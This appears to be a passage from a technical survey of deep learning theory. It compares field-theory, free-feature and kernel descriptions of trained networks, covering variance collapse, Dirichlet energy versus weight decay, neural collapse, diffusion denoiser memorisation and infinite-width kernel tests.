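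Each cell below gives two mean squared errors on test data. The first is for the predicted mean, and the second is for the predicted standard deviation compared with the actual size of the error.

| Data set | Diagonal search | β-NLL, first paper | β-NLL, extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | 0.80, 0.80 | 4.41, 4.35 | 0.69, 0.52 |
| Concrete | 0.11, 0.30 | 15, 130,000 | 0.55, 1.09 |
| Housing | 1.22, 0.76 | 850, 850 | 0.32, 0.88 |
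| Power | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.03, 0.04 | 0.09, 0.31 |
| Yacht | 0.01, 0.01 | 340, 340 | 0.01, 1.33 |
| ClimSim solar flux | 0.29, 0.12 | 0.49, 0.29 | 0.38, 0.32 |

The diagonal search results are the same in both papers, but most of the β-NLL results changed greatly even though the described training settings did not. In the first paper, the diagonal search appears to have a large advantage, partly because β-NLL diverged on several data sets. A fuller table in that paper also gives the Yacht errors as 34. In the extended version, the diagonal search is still better on Concrete, Power and ClimSim, but β-NLL predicts the mean much better on Housing and is better on both measures for Sine. The extended version is inconsistent about Sine, since its fuller table keeps the old β-NLL errors of about 4.4.

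Some of the models from the diagonal search don't seem to be in the stable region. On Housing, the selected model does worse than always predicting the average, which would give an error of about 1 because the data are standardised. On Sine, the errors of the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.7968 to four decimal places, as would happen if the predicted standard deviation were almost zero, because its error would then be just the error of the mean. Noise makes up about half of the variance in Sine, so the true mean would have an error of about 0.51. Joining the noisy training labels with straight lines, which memorises them, would give an error of about 0.85, and the model's error is closer to that.

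This may be because Wong-Toi and colleagues choose the two points on the diagonal using training data. A model that memorises every label and predicts zero noise has no training error on either measure, so the criterion favours the failure the search is meant to avoid. Choosing the points on separate validation data would test the diagonal more fairly.

They also trained ensembles of six networks by maximum likelihood without penalties. These often failed, as the theory would suggest, with infinite errors in the standard deviation on the artificial data sets and an error of 4.6 billion on ClimSim. But on Power, the ensemble had lower errors than either alternative, at 0.018 for the mean and 0.009 for the standard deviation, so unpenalised training can still work on some real data sets.

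Wong-Toi and colleagues say that their numerical solutions of the field theory are not accurate enough to determine the best penalties for a real model. The diagonal search still requires training many networks.

### Held-out data instead of a penalty on the mean

Jordahn and colleagues question whether penalising the mean is the right remedy. Very large networks can keep improving on new data after they have fitted every training label, and a penalty strong enough to prevent an exact fit might stop that improvement. Tuning the penalties is also often impractical for large models.

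They train the mean network in the usual way, freeze it, and fit the variance on data it hasn't seen. The errors on these examples don't vanish, so they don't push the estimated variance to zero. The variance model is a linear layer applied to features from several of the network's hidden layers, because the last one may have discarded information that affects only the noise. For example, if one input determines the mean and another determines the noise, a network trained only on the mean can ignore the second input.

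On QM9, a data set of molecular properties, their method achieved an average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) of −3.46 for a molecule's internal energy at absolute zero, compared with −2.98 for the best jointly trained network. For polarisability, their method did worse, at −1.04 against −1.40. They also found that many existing methods perform well if one trains the mean to convergence and then uses held-out data to correct the scale of the variance.

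These results fit the field theory's explanation of the collapse, which requires zero error on the data that determine the precision. But they also show that something other than a penalty on the mean can prevent the collapse.

### How similar are Dirichlet energy and weight decay?

*The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* (2021) suggests that the Dirichlet energy may be the right generalisation of the squared weights to other networks, because the two penalties are equal for linear models. The equality holds only for a single layer of weights, though. Under weight decay, a linear network with L layers represents the function w·x at a cost of |w|^(2/L). Doubling the slope quadruples the Dirichlet energy at every depth, but raises this cost by only 41% at L = 4.

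Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) provide the experimental support in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*. They measured the Dirichlet energy over the training data and found that it fell as they strengthened weight decay. Their explanation is that a ReLU network's gradient at any input is a product of its weight matrices, with some units switched off, so smaller weights are likely to give a smaller gradient. They also state that one cannot directly equate weight decay with a penalty on Dirichlet energy in nonlinear networks. Dirichlet energy also fell when they penalised steep loss surfaces or added noise to the labels, so the effect is not specific to weight decay.

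An inequality between the penalties accounts for the experiments, but the penalties are not equivalent. The steepness of a network with one hidden layer never exceeds its representation cost R(f), so its Dirichlet energy is at most R(f)². But Dirichlet energy puts no upper limit on representation cost. On the interval from 0 to 1, a line of slope 1 and a zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 both have a Dirichlet energy of 1. If the zigzag has 100 bends, its representation cost is at least 200, compared with 2 for the line.

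The difference also changes the transition in the simple case, where capturing a fraction m of the pattern adds cm² to the Dirichlet penalty. Under weight decay with free biases, the penalty on a function scaled by m grows as m^(2/L), so the outcome differs at each depth L.

| Penalty | Cost of a fraction m | What happens as c falls |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet energy | cm² | The mean captures up to half the pattern, then jumps to a perfect fit |
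| Weight decay, one hidden layer | cm | The mean stays flat until c = 1, then jumps to a perfect fit |
| Weight decay, three hidden layers | c√m | The flat mean remains a local minimum for every c above 0 |

With three hidden layers, as in the experiments, the mean can end up either flat or overfitted at any penalty strength, and the starting weights can determine which occurs. This would help explain why the networks have sharper boundaries than the field theory and why their results vary between runs. It doesn't prove that the penalty is the cause, because the networks also differ from the field theory in how they train and how much data they receive.

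### Almost free spikes

The analogy is worst when there are several inputs and finitely many data points. Suppose the inputs have density 1, and put a cone of height 1 and radius ε over one data point. Its slope is 1/ε, so its Dirichlet energy is the volume of a ball of radius ε divided by ε². With one input this is 2/ε, which prevents narrow spikes. With three inputs it is 4πε/3, or 0.042 when ε = 0.01. With 13 inputs, as in the Housing data, a cone of radius 0.1 has energy of about 10⁻¹¹.

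Two inputs are the borderline case. A cone then has an energy of π whatever its radius, but a spike that is flat out to a radius a and then falls logarithmically to zero at a distance of 1 can have less. Its energy is 2π/log(1/a), which is 0.45 at a = 10⁻⁶ and 0.23 at a = 10⁻¹², and approaches zero as a shrinks.

With two or more inputs, the mean can therefore fit any finite set of labels exactly at almost no penalty, and the precision can then rise without limit. Taken literally, the theory predicts this collapse for every UCI data set at every setting with ρ > 0. The trained networks behave differently because weight decay penalises narrow spikes heavily, regardless of the number of inputs.

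Researchers in semi-supervised learning, where only a few of many data points have labels, met the same problem earlier. A standard method fits a function that matches the labels and has a low Dirichlet energy over all the points. *Analysis of $p$-Laplacian Regularization in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2017) credits Nadler, Srebro and Zhou with showing that, when the function has two or more inputs, it becomes uninformative as the number of unlabelled points grows. *Analysis and algorithms for $\ell_p$-based semi-supervised learning on graphs* (2019) reports a test with two labelled and 100,000 unlabelled points on a square, where the method produced a nearly constant surface with a spike near each labelled point.

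Cabannes, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming the curse of dimensionality with Laplacian regularization in semi-supervised learning*, show why the field theory can still look well behaved. The penalised problem has a smooth solution if the squared error is averaged over the whole distribution of inputs. The spikes return when that average is replaced with a sum over finitely many labels.

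The number of labels needed to prevent spikes depends on the distance between the points that the method compares. According to *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates* (2020), spikes form if the labelled share of the points is much smaller than the square of that distance, and disappear if it is much larger. Wong-Toi and colleagues label every point on their grid, so their calculations always have enough labels to prevent spikes. Real data sets are much sparser. A grid with only two points along each of 124 inputs would need 2 × 10³⁷ examples, compared with ten million from ClimSim.

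In their continuous theory, Wong-Toi and colleagues treat the labels as a function y(x) with finite Dirichlet energy, but labels with independent noise at every input don't have finite energy. On a grid, halving the spacing makes the squared slope of such noise four times as large. For Sine, a mean that passes through all 4,096 labels has a Dirichlet energy of about a million, and the energy grows without limit as the grid gets finer. The solutions on the grid are still well defined, so this is a problem for the continuous theory.

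The extended version also describes the functions with finite Dirichlet energy, ignoring constants, as an RKHS. This is correct for one input variable, but with more than one, the energy no longer limits a function's value at a point, which an RKHS norm must do.

Wong-Toi and colleagues solved the field theory numerically only for one input variable, where the analogy works best. In that case, minimising the Dirichlet energy gives straight lines between the data points, which also minimise the weight-decay penalty for one hidden layer. The similar diagrams for the UCI data show that networks with more inputs pass through the same kinds of regions, but these diagrams don't test the Dirichlet energy in higher dimensions.

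A stronger penalty would remove the spikes. El Alaoui, Cheng and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic behavior of $\ell_p$-based Laplacian regularization in semi-supervised learning*, found that raising the length of the gradient to a power of at least d + 1, instead of squaring it, gives smooth solutions. For ClimSim the power would have to be at least 125, and Cabannes and colleagues warn that high powers are likely to be unstable. They prefer to add an RKHS norm to the Dirichlet energy. The representation cost would also exclude spikes and match what weight decay does, but it depends on depth, an architectural detail that the field theory was meant to make unnecessary.

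## What happens when part or all of a network is replaced by a completely free function?

Wong-Toi and colleagues replaced two networks with free functions but kept a penalty on how steep those functions are. Two other models remove more of the structure. One, for classifiers, treats the last hidden layer's output on each training example as a free vector and penalises only the size of these vectors. The other, for image generators, replaces the whole network with a function that has no penalty. Both models have exact solutions. The classifier solution resembles what trained networks do on their training data, but the image generator solution can only copy the training set, which good generators don't do.

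### A classifier with free features

A classifier with K classes usually ends in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers h, its features, and the last layer computes a score wⱼ·h for each class j. The predicted probability of class j is proportional to e^(wⱼ·h), and the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the correct class.

Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed dropping the earlier layers and optimising the features of every training example directly. The justification for this unconstrained features model is overparameterisation, since a network that can fit any labels can presumably give its training examples any features too. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, studied a version close to ordinary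 training. With n examples in each class, and leaving out the biases, they minimise

average cross-entropy + (λ_W/2)(sum of squared last-layer weights) + (λ_H/2)(sum of squared features)

The inputs appear nowhere in this problem, only the labels.

At the minimum, all examples of a class have the same features. If two examples of a class had different features, replacing both with their average would not raise the average loss, because the cross-entropy is a convex function of the features. It would also lower the penalty, because the squared length of the average is strictly less than the average of the squared lengths.

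That leaves one feature vector per class. The scores then form a K × K matrix Z with one column per class. Z is the product of the last-layer weights and the class feature vectors, so its penalty is the same as for a linear network with L = 2. This penalty is c times the sum of the singular values of Z, where c = √(nλ_Wλ_H).

Both the loss and this penalty are convex, and neither depends on how we number the classes. Take any table, renumber the classes in every possible way, and average the results. By convexity the average is at least as good as the original table. It has one value along the diagonal and another value everywhere else. Subtracting the mean of each column doesn't change the probabilities and can't increase the penalty, so some best table has the form

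Z = α(I − J/K)

where I is the identity matrix and every entry of J is 1. When the weights and class vectors balance, the inner products between class vectors are proportional to the entries of the same matrix. They are 1 − 1/K for a class with itself and −1/K for two different classes, so the cosine of the angle between any two classes is −1/(K − 1).

For three classes, the cosine between any two class vectors is −1/2, so the vectors point 120° apart in a plane. For ten classes, the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96°. Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame. No K directions with equal angles between them can be farther apart. If K vectors of length 1 all have the same pairwise cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. A squared length can't be negative, so c is at least −1/(K − 1).

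The penalty's strength affects only the scale α. At the best α, the classifier assigns a total probability of c(K − 1) to the wrong classes, so with three classes and c = 0.01 it assigns 98% to the correct class on every training example. If c is 1/K or more, the penalty outweighs the loss and all the features shrink to zero.

The averaging argument shows that this arrangement is optimal, and Zhu and colleagues prove that it is the only optimum, up to rotation, when the features have at least K dimensions. With more than K dimensions, every local minimum is also global, and at any other stationary point there is a direction in which the loss decreases. Gradient descent from a random start should therefore find the optimum, even though the problem isn't convex in the weights and features.

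### Collapse in trained networks

Trained networks show the same pattern. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three architectures on seven standard data sets and kept training them well after they classified every training example correctly. The features of each class converged towards a single point, and for K classes, the cosines between class means approached −1/(K − 1). The last layer's weight vectors lined up with the class means, so the classifier in effect picked the class with the nearest mean. Papyan, Han and Donoho named this neural collapse.

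These measurements are taken after subtracting the average of all features. Without that step, the cosines could not be negative, because the features usually come out of a ReLU and have no negative entries. A ReLU layer can at most make the class vectors perpendicular, and K perpendicular vectors of equal length form the equal-angle arrangement once their average is subtracted.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the model's simplifications matter. They trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with three different optimisers, and it showed neural collapse every time. They also compared ordinary weight decay with the model's penalty, which applies only to the features and the last layer. On MNIST, test accuracy was 99.60% with weight decay and 99.57% with the model's penalty; on CIFAR-10, it was 78.42% and 77.92%. When they fixed the last layer from the start in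 the equal-angle arrangement the theory predicts, accuracy did not fall.

Collapse is not always complete, though, and it can take a long time. Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, trained a small fully connected network with cross-entropy for 600 epochs (passes through the data). The network classified every training example correctly from epoch 10, but the variation within classes never fell below 7.6% of the variation between them. Switching to the squared error after 200 epochs brought this ratio below 1%.

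Rupa also measured the average length of the feature vectors at the moment of collapse. For a given architecture and data set, this length hardly depended on depth, width or weight decay. When Rupa multiplied the features by 0.3 or by 3 partway through training, their length returned to the same value. A calculation with free features explains its rough size. But changing the architecture raised the length by 23% on one data set and by 458% on another. The free-feature model cannot predict these increases because it includes neither inputs nor an architecture.

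Inputs also matter in the smallest networks. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) analyses a network with one hidden layer, no weight decay and very small initial weights. It assumes that inner products between inputs are positive within a class and negative between classes. The features of each class then converge to a single direction but not a single point, possibly because one hidden layer is too limited to remove the differences in length. The directions for different classes are perpendicular, as expected after a ReLU.

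### More layers after the free features

The argument for equal angles relied on convexity, but the penalty on linear networks is not convex when L > 2. Suppose m weight matrices follow the free features, with no nonlinearity between them. The score table is then a product of m + 1 factors, and the penalty is proportional to the sum of σ^(2/(m+1)) over the table's singular values σ. The original model is the case m = 1. For larger m, the penalty favours low rank, and averaging a table over all numberings of the classes can make it worse.

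Four classes are enough to show the effect. In the equal-angle arrangement, the score table has three nonzero singular values, all equal to α. In the paired arrangement, classes 1 and 2 are at opposite ends of one axis and classes 3 and 4 are at opposite ends of another. Each class then has a score of α for itself, −α for its partner and 0 for the other two. This score table has only two nonzero singular values, both equal to 2α. The cross-entropy is log(1 + 3e^(−α)) for equal angles and log(1 + 2e^(−α) + e^(−2α)) for pairs, so pairs always fit slightly better at the same α. The table below compares the penalties, omitting the common factor α^(2/(m+1)).

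| Weight matrices after the features (m) | Four classes, equal angles | Four classes, pairs | Six classes, equal angles | Six classes, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.17 | 5 | 4.76 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.83 | 5 | 4.24 |

Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, use this comparison to prove that neural collapse is not a global minimum with three or more matrices and at least four classes, or with two matrices and at least six classes. In very deep models the rank can fall to two, regardless of the number of classes. Two dimensions are enough because the classes can be placed around a circle and scored by their inner product with the input's features, and each input still scores highest for its own class.

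Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, had already found better solutions than collapse for ReLU layers and the squared error. Their proof covers three matrices with at least ten classes, and four or more matrices with at least six. For ten classes, the construction uses only five features in the middle layers, and each class activates a different pair of them. The last hidden layer has one unit for each pair, with weight −1 on the two features in that pair and +1 on the other three. After the ReLU, this unit is active only for classes whose pairs share no feature with its own. The ten resulting patterns are linearly independent, so the output layer can separate all ten classes although the middle layers have rank 5 instead of 10.

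In all of these ReLU models, examples of the same class still have identical features in the last hidden layer at the optimum, and only the equal angles between classes are lost.

Deep networks nevertheless often show the equal angles. In experiments by Súkeník and colleagues, strong weight decay, a high learning rate or a narrow network led to low-rank solutions, while the opposite settings often led to collapse. They conclude that when training finds collapse in such a model, the reason is the optimiser's bias towards it, not global optimality. Garrod and Keating offer two reasons for linear layers. When the penalty is weak, collapsed solutions remain stationary points with no direction of downward curvature, so gradient descent can settle there. The second reason, which they present as a heuristic, is that as width increases, the set of weights that produce collapse gains dimensions faster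 than the set that produces low-rank solutions.

### Collapse in whole ResNets and transformers

These results all assume that the earlier layers can produce any features, with a penalty only on the features' size. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, prove that this assumption becomes true for two modern architectures, ResNets and transformers, as they get deeper. Both consist of blocks that each add a correction to their input, and transformers are the architecture behind most language models.

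For example, suppose a ResNet with L blocks has to multiply a single number by e^a. If every block multiplies by 1 + a/L, the product approaches e^a as L grows. Each block's weight is a/L, so the sum of squared weights is L · (a/L)² = a²/L, which goes to zero. In a fully connected network, by contrast, every layer needs weights of about 1 just to pass the number on.

For real data, the proof assigns a group of blocks to each training example. Each group moves its own example along a smooth path to the desired position and leaves the others where they are. As the number of blocks L grows, the total penalty on these movements vanishes, leaving only the last layer's penalty. A normalisation step gives all feature vectors the same length, so they need no separate penalty. The problem then becomes an unconstrained features model with features on a sphere, and its optimum is neural collapse for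 both cross-entropy and squared error. The distance from perfect collapse shrinks roughly as L^(−1/2), so quadrupling the number of blocks roughly halves it.

The low-rank solutions don't interfere here, because a residual block with zero weights copies its input without adding any penalty. A deep ResNet can therefore arrange the features in its early blocks and set the weights of all remaining blocks to zero, whereas a fully connected network incurs a penalty for every extra dimension in every layer. The earlier layers can thus be left out of the description only if one knows what penalty they would have added.

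The theorem with ordinary weight decay covers blocks with one weight matrix between the input and the correction. Many practical architectures use two, so the correction depends on a product of two weights. Each weight has to be about √(a/L), and the sum of squares over all blocks is 2a at any depth. For this case, Súkeník and colleagues require the weight decay outside the last layer to shrink faster than 1/log L, and they give a data set on which collapse doesn't occur without this condition. The theorem also requires identical inputs to have identical labels. Text prediction doesn't meet this condition because one passage can have many continuations, and the optimum is then generally not a collapsed solution.

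Like most results on representation cost, the theorem concerns global minima. To see whether gradient descent behaves similarly, Súkeník and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 34 blocks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of film reviews. Collapse became more complete with depth on all three datasets, although they excluded the transformer runs that did not converge.

### What collapse says about new data

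The unconstrained features model assigns a vector to each training example but to no other input. The loss in ordinary regression likewise doesn't constrain a completely free function's values outside the training inputs.

Experiments confirm that this gap matters. When Zhu and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, sufficiently wide networks still collapsed while memorising the labels, although such networks cannot classify new images better than chance. With the correct labels, the three optimisers reached the same collapsed arrangement but clearly different test accuracies.

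Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, also measured the features of test images, which did not collapse in any combination of data set and architecture they tried. When they increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, test features became less spread out within each class, but training features became more spread out. They stopped training at a fixed loss, and expect training features to collapse completely at every training-set size if training continues indefinitely. They conclude that neural collapse is mainly an optimisation phenomenon.

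They also argue that complete collapse on new data would make the features less useful for other tasks. Suppose a network learns to separate animals from objects, with five kinds of each, and maps every image to one of two points. A classifier given only these points cannot tell the five kinds of animal apart, or the five kinds of object, so its accuracy on all ten kinds is at most 20%. Their experiments showed a milder version of this effect. They trained networks on two broad classes, saved them at different stages, then retrained them to recognise the original classes. The more the features had collapsed on the training set, the lower the final accuracy.

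One response is to put the inputs back into the theory. In *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) study a network with three layers of weights whose first hidden layer is infinitely wide and learns features from the data. They prove that the classes are nearly collapsed at any nearly stationary point with a small enough loss. If the classes are well separated in input space, training can both reach such a point and drive the test error towards zero. Collapse is therefore compatible with good predictions, but the predictions are good because the data are well separated, not because the classes collapse.

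### A denoiser with no restrictions

For image generators, the free function has a definite value at every input, including new ones. A diffusion model uses a denoiser, a network trained to predict a training image from a copy with random noise added. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly at lower and lower noise levels.

Suppose we add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel of a randomly chosen training image, and minimise the average squared error over all images and all possible noise. Let D(x) be the denoiser's prediction for a noisy image x. The noisy image could have come from any of the training images x₁, …, x_N, with a likelihood proportional to e^(−|x − xᵢ|²/(2σ²)). Up to a constant, x therefore contributes

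Σᵢ e^(−|x − xᵢ|²/(2σ²)) |D(x) − xᵢ|²

to the loss. If D is a free function, we can choose its value at each x separately. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives a weighted average of the training images:

D(x) = w₁(x)x₁ + … + w_N(x)x_N

where each weight wᵢ(x) is proportional to e^(−|x − xᵢ|²/(2σ²)) and the weights add up to 1.

The solution is unique even without a penalty, unlike in ordinary regression, because the noise spreads every training image over the whole input space, so the loss depends on D everywhere.

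With one-pixel images and the two training points 1 and −1, the formula simplifies to

D(x) = (e^(x/σ²) − e^(−x/σ²)) / (e^(x/σ²) + e^(−x/σ²)) = tanh(x/σ²)

At x = 0.3 the prediction is 0.29 if σ = 1, 0.83 if σ = 0.5, and within a millionth of 1 if σ = 0.2. When there is a lot of noise, the denoiser outputs a value between the two training points, and as the noise decreases, its output approaches the nearer one.

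This denoiser can't generate new images. If the generator follows it exactly, in small enough steps, its images at noise level σ have the same distribution as training images with that much noise added, so only training images remain when σ reaches zero. In the one-pixel example, positive starting values end at 1 and negative starting values end at −1.

With realistic images, the optimal denoiser singles out one training image much earlier. Suppose two small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each typically differ by 0.5 in every number, so their squared distance is 768. Given a copy of one photograph with noise at σ = 2, four times the typical difference, the denoiser typically gives the other photograph a weight of e^(−96) relative to the first. It can therefore identify the exact training image when a person would see only static.

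### Trained denoisers agree on something else

Successful diffusion models generate images that are far from anything in their training data, so their denoisers can't be this optimum. Different models also depart from it in similar ways. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave different diffusion models the same starting noise and used a sampling procedure without further randomness. The models produced nearly identical images, so they had learned nearly the same mapping from noise to images.

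The models trained on few images learned the distribution of the training set itself, as the free optimum does, but those trained on many learned something closer to the distribution the images came from.

*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie et al., 2023) provides even stronger evidence against memorisation. Denoisers trained on non-overlapping sets of images were nearly the same. The free optima for two such sets would be completely different, because each can generate only images from its own set. The similarity between the trained networks must therefore come from the general statistics of the images, the architecture, the training procedure, or some combination of these.

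### Why training misses the optimum

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain that two properties of a convolutional network with small filters prevent it from computing the free optimum. Each output pixel depends mainly on the patch of the input around it (locality), and the network applies the same rule at every position (equivariance).

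The derivation above still works under these restrictions if we apply it to each pixel separately. With locality alone, the best prediction for a pixel is a weighted average of that pixel's values in the training images, with weights that depend only on how patches compare. For example, if the training images are the two-pixel images (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and each patch is a single pixel, the prediction for each pixel is tanh(x/σ²). Each pixel ends at 1 or −1 regardless of the other, so the generator also produces the new images (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Equivariance adds patches from other positions to the average. Each pixel can then end at either value even if (1, −1) is the only training image, and the generator produces all four combinations.

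In larger images, different regions can follow different training images, while overlapping patches keep neighbouring regions consistent. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic. After adjusting a single setting that varies with the noise level, they predicted the individual images that trained convolutional networks would generate. The median r² between prediction and output was 0.94 to 0.96 (1 is a perfect match) on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, MNIST and the face collection CelebA. This agreement is unusually detailed for a theory of trained networks, but the theory covers only networks built entirely from convolutions. Many image generators also use attention, which connects distant parts of an image directly.

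Lukoianov and colleagues instead trace locality to the data. Their 2025 paper, cited in the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), is titled "Locality in image diffusion models emerges from data statistics". A simple calculation with the best linear denoiser for two pixels, each with variance 1 and added noise of σ = 1, makes this plausible. If the pixels have a correlation of 0.9, as neighbours might, the prediction for one of them gives weight 0.37 to its own noisy value and 0.28 to the other's. If the correlation is 0.05, as for distant pixels, the weights are 0.50 and 0.01, so the denoiser is local even though its form doesn't require it.

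But data statistics can't be the whole explanation, because the optimal free function is fitted to the same data and memorises it. Something else must keep the network close to a simpler function, such as the linear one in this calculation.

Limited training time could keep a network from memorising its training data. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire et al., 2025) attributes the absence of memorisation to training dynamics that regularise the network. This agrees with the fixed-kernel result that gradient descent learns smooth patterns long before jagged ones, so stopping early acts as smoothing. At low noise, the free optimum is very jagged. For the training points ±1, its slope at zero is 1/σ², which is 100 at σ = 0.1.

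A calculation with one-pixel images suggests why large training sets help. Let N training points be evenly spaced over an interval of length 1, and let σ be a fifth of the spacing. The free optimum is a staircase with a flat stretch around each training point and a slope of 6.25 halfway between neighbours. Its slope changes by a total of 12.5 at each step, so its weight-decay penalty with one hidden layer is about 12.5N. The straight line D(x) = x has a penalty of 2 and a squared error of σ², or 1/(25N²). As N grows, memorising therefore incurs a larger penalty and improves the fit less. The staircase also takes longer to learn because its steps get narrower.

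Zhang and colleagues' models learned the training distribution when the training set was small. A network confined to small patches could not memorise whole images, however few there were, so locality can't have been a fixed limit for those models. An explanation based on smoothness or training time accounts for the dependence on N more naturally, but it doesn't by itself predict which new images a network will generate, whereas Kamb and Ganguli's theory does.

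Architecture still seems to influence which simple denoiser a network learns. Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute the success of denoisers to a preference for oscillating patterns that adapt to the shapes in an image. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further evidence of these patterns in convolutional networks, but transformers did not appear to produce them. Data whose strongest correlations link distant pixels would help test whether locality is built into the architecture or learned from the data, because the two would then lead to different denoisers.

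## How closely do networks of practical size follow these descriptions?

The fixed-kernel limit is the easiest description to test because it gives a definite prediction for every input. *Neural Tangents* (2019), which introduced software for such calculations, compared the exact infinite-width prediction with the average of 100 trained networks whose hidden layers had 2,048 units. The two agreed closely, but on a toy regression problem, which is an easier test than real images.

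### Image classifiers and their kernels

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) reports the most systematic early comparison, mainly on CIFAR-10. The fully connected networks had three layers of width 2,048, and the convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels. The researchers first trained the networks under conditions close to those the theory assumes, with squared error, a small constant learning rate and no weight decay. They then changed one part of the training at a time.

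| Architecture | More accurate in the base case | What changed the result |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Kernel | Averaging several trained networks closed the gap |
| Convolutional, no pooling | Kernel | Weight decay with early stopping put the network ahead |
| Convolutional, with pooling | Network | Averaging several networks increased its lead |

The last row agrees with what Arora and colleagues found in 2019. The result in the first row arises because a finite network's predictions depend on its random starting weights, while the kernel prediction is an average over all of them. Averaging the predictions of trained networks removes most of this randomness and brings them close to the kernel's. For convolutional networks with pooling, averaging widens the gap, so randomness can't be the reason they differ from their kernels.

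Ordinary training methods also made networks depart from the kernel description. Weight decay raised accuracy by one or two percentage points for every architecture, and large learning rates usually helped too. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas a penalty on the RKHS norm pulls them towards their starting values, so the two select different functions even in a very wide network. Lee and colleagues also found that weight sharing helped only in narrow networks far from the kernel regime, which supports the earlier conjecture that sharing matters because trained networks depart from the limit.

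Another test is to train the network's linear approximation around its starting weights. For the pooled convolutional network, this version had not reached 90% accuracy on the training images after more than 10 million steps, and its test accuracy was about 70%. Both the real network and the infinite-width kernel did better. Pooling makes some patterns about 1,000 times slower to learn in the linear model, and the real network evidently avoids this slowdown by changing its features.

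These comparisons used small data sets because kernels take a lot of computation. Computing the kernel of a pooled network on CIFAR-10 involves every pair of pixel positions in every pair of images, and took about 1,200 GPU hours. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023) explains that exact kernel regression also needs time proportional to the cube of the number of examples and memory proportional to the square. Going from 50,000 examples to 5 million therefore multiplies the time by a million. As a result, researchers had measured how networks improve over many orders of magnitude of data, but had not measured this for their kernels.

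### Kernel predictions at realistic widths

Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) tested consequences of the fixed-kernel limit rather than its accuracy in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*. One is that the network should be almost linear in its weights over the whole distance that training has to cover. A theorem about natural gradient descent, a fast training method, expresses this condition as a number that must be at most ½.

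For a network with one hidden layer and only 16 data points, this number stayed above ½ even at a width of 10 million. The theory suggests why. The change in the network's gradients shrinks only as the sixth root of the width, so making it ten times smaller requires a network a million times wider. For a WideResNet, a standard image classifier, trained on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the number was many orders of magnitude too large, and adding data made it worse. The condition is sufficient for fast training but not necessary, so failing it does not prove that the kernel's predictions are wrong.

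The other two tests concern behaviour directly. In one, an algorithm repeatedly chose an action, observed a reward and used a network to estimate which action would be best. Kernel theory gives a formula for how much such an algorithm should explore. With this formula, the algorithm explored so much that it often did no better than choosing at random, and increasing the network's width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference. Using a well-chosen constant in place of the formula worked much better.

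The final test was whether wide networks forget little of their old tasks when they learn a new one, as they should if their weights hardly move. Small networks with one hidden layer forgot less as they became wider. WideResNets did so only if training stopped early, before they had learned each task well. When Wenger and colleagues trained them to high accuracy, forgetting did not fall with width and the weights still moved a long way. These results apply to networks initialised as the kernel theory prescribes or with common software defaults, but not to networks that use the feature-learning scaling.

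The newest experiments support the kernel description when activations are smooth and training steps are small enough for the theory to apply. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares networks of widths 64, 128, 256 and 512 with the corresponding infinite-width kernel under these conditions. After a brief initial phase, the wider networks stayed closer to the kernel's predictions for the rest of training, and their test errors approached the kernel's.

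### A kernel for fine-tuning

More surprisingly, the fixed-kernel description also succeeds for fine-tuning, in which a language model already trained on a large body of text is trained further on a smaller, specialised data set. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that fine-tuning changed the tangent kernel's overall size, but the cosine similarity between the matrices of kernel values before and after was typically above 0.99. Multiplying a kernel by a constant changes how fast training proceeds but not which exact fit it reaches, so the kernel could be treated as fixed for many purposes.

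*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats fine-tuning with a penalty as kernel regression in the function space defined by the model's tangent kernel. The kernel in these results comes from a particular trained model, not an infinitely wide random one. It contains features the model learned earlier, so it can describe the final adjustment but doesn't explain how those features arose.

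### Do wider networks learn the same function?

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, suggests that the fixed-kernel limit is not the right one to study because it lacks feature learning. Researchers usually approach the feature-learning limit through the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, which scales the initial weights and learning rates with width so that features change by a similar amount at any width.

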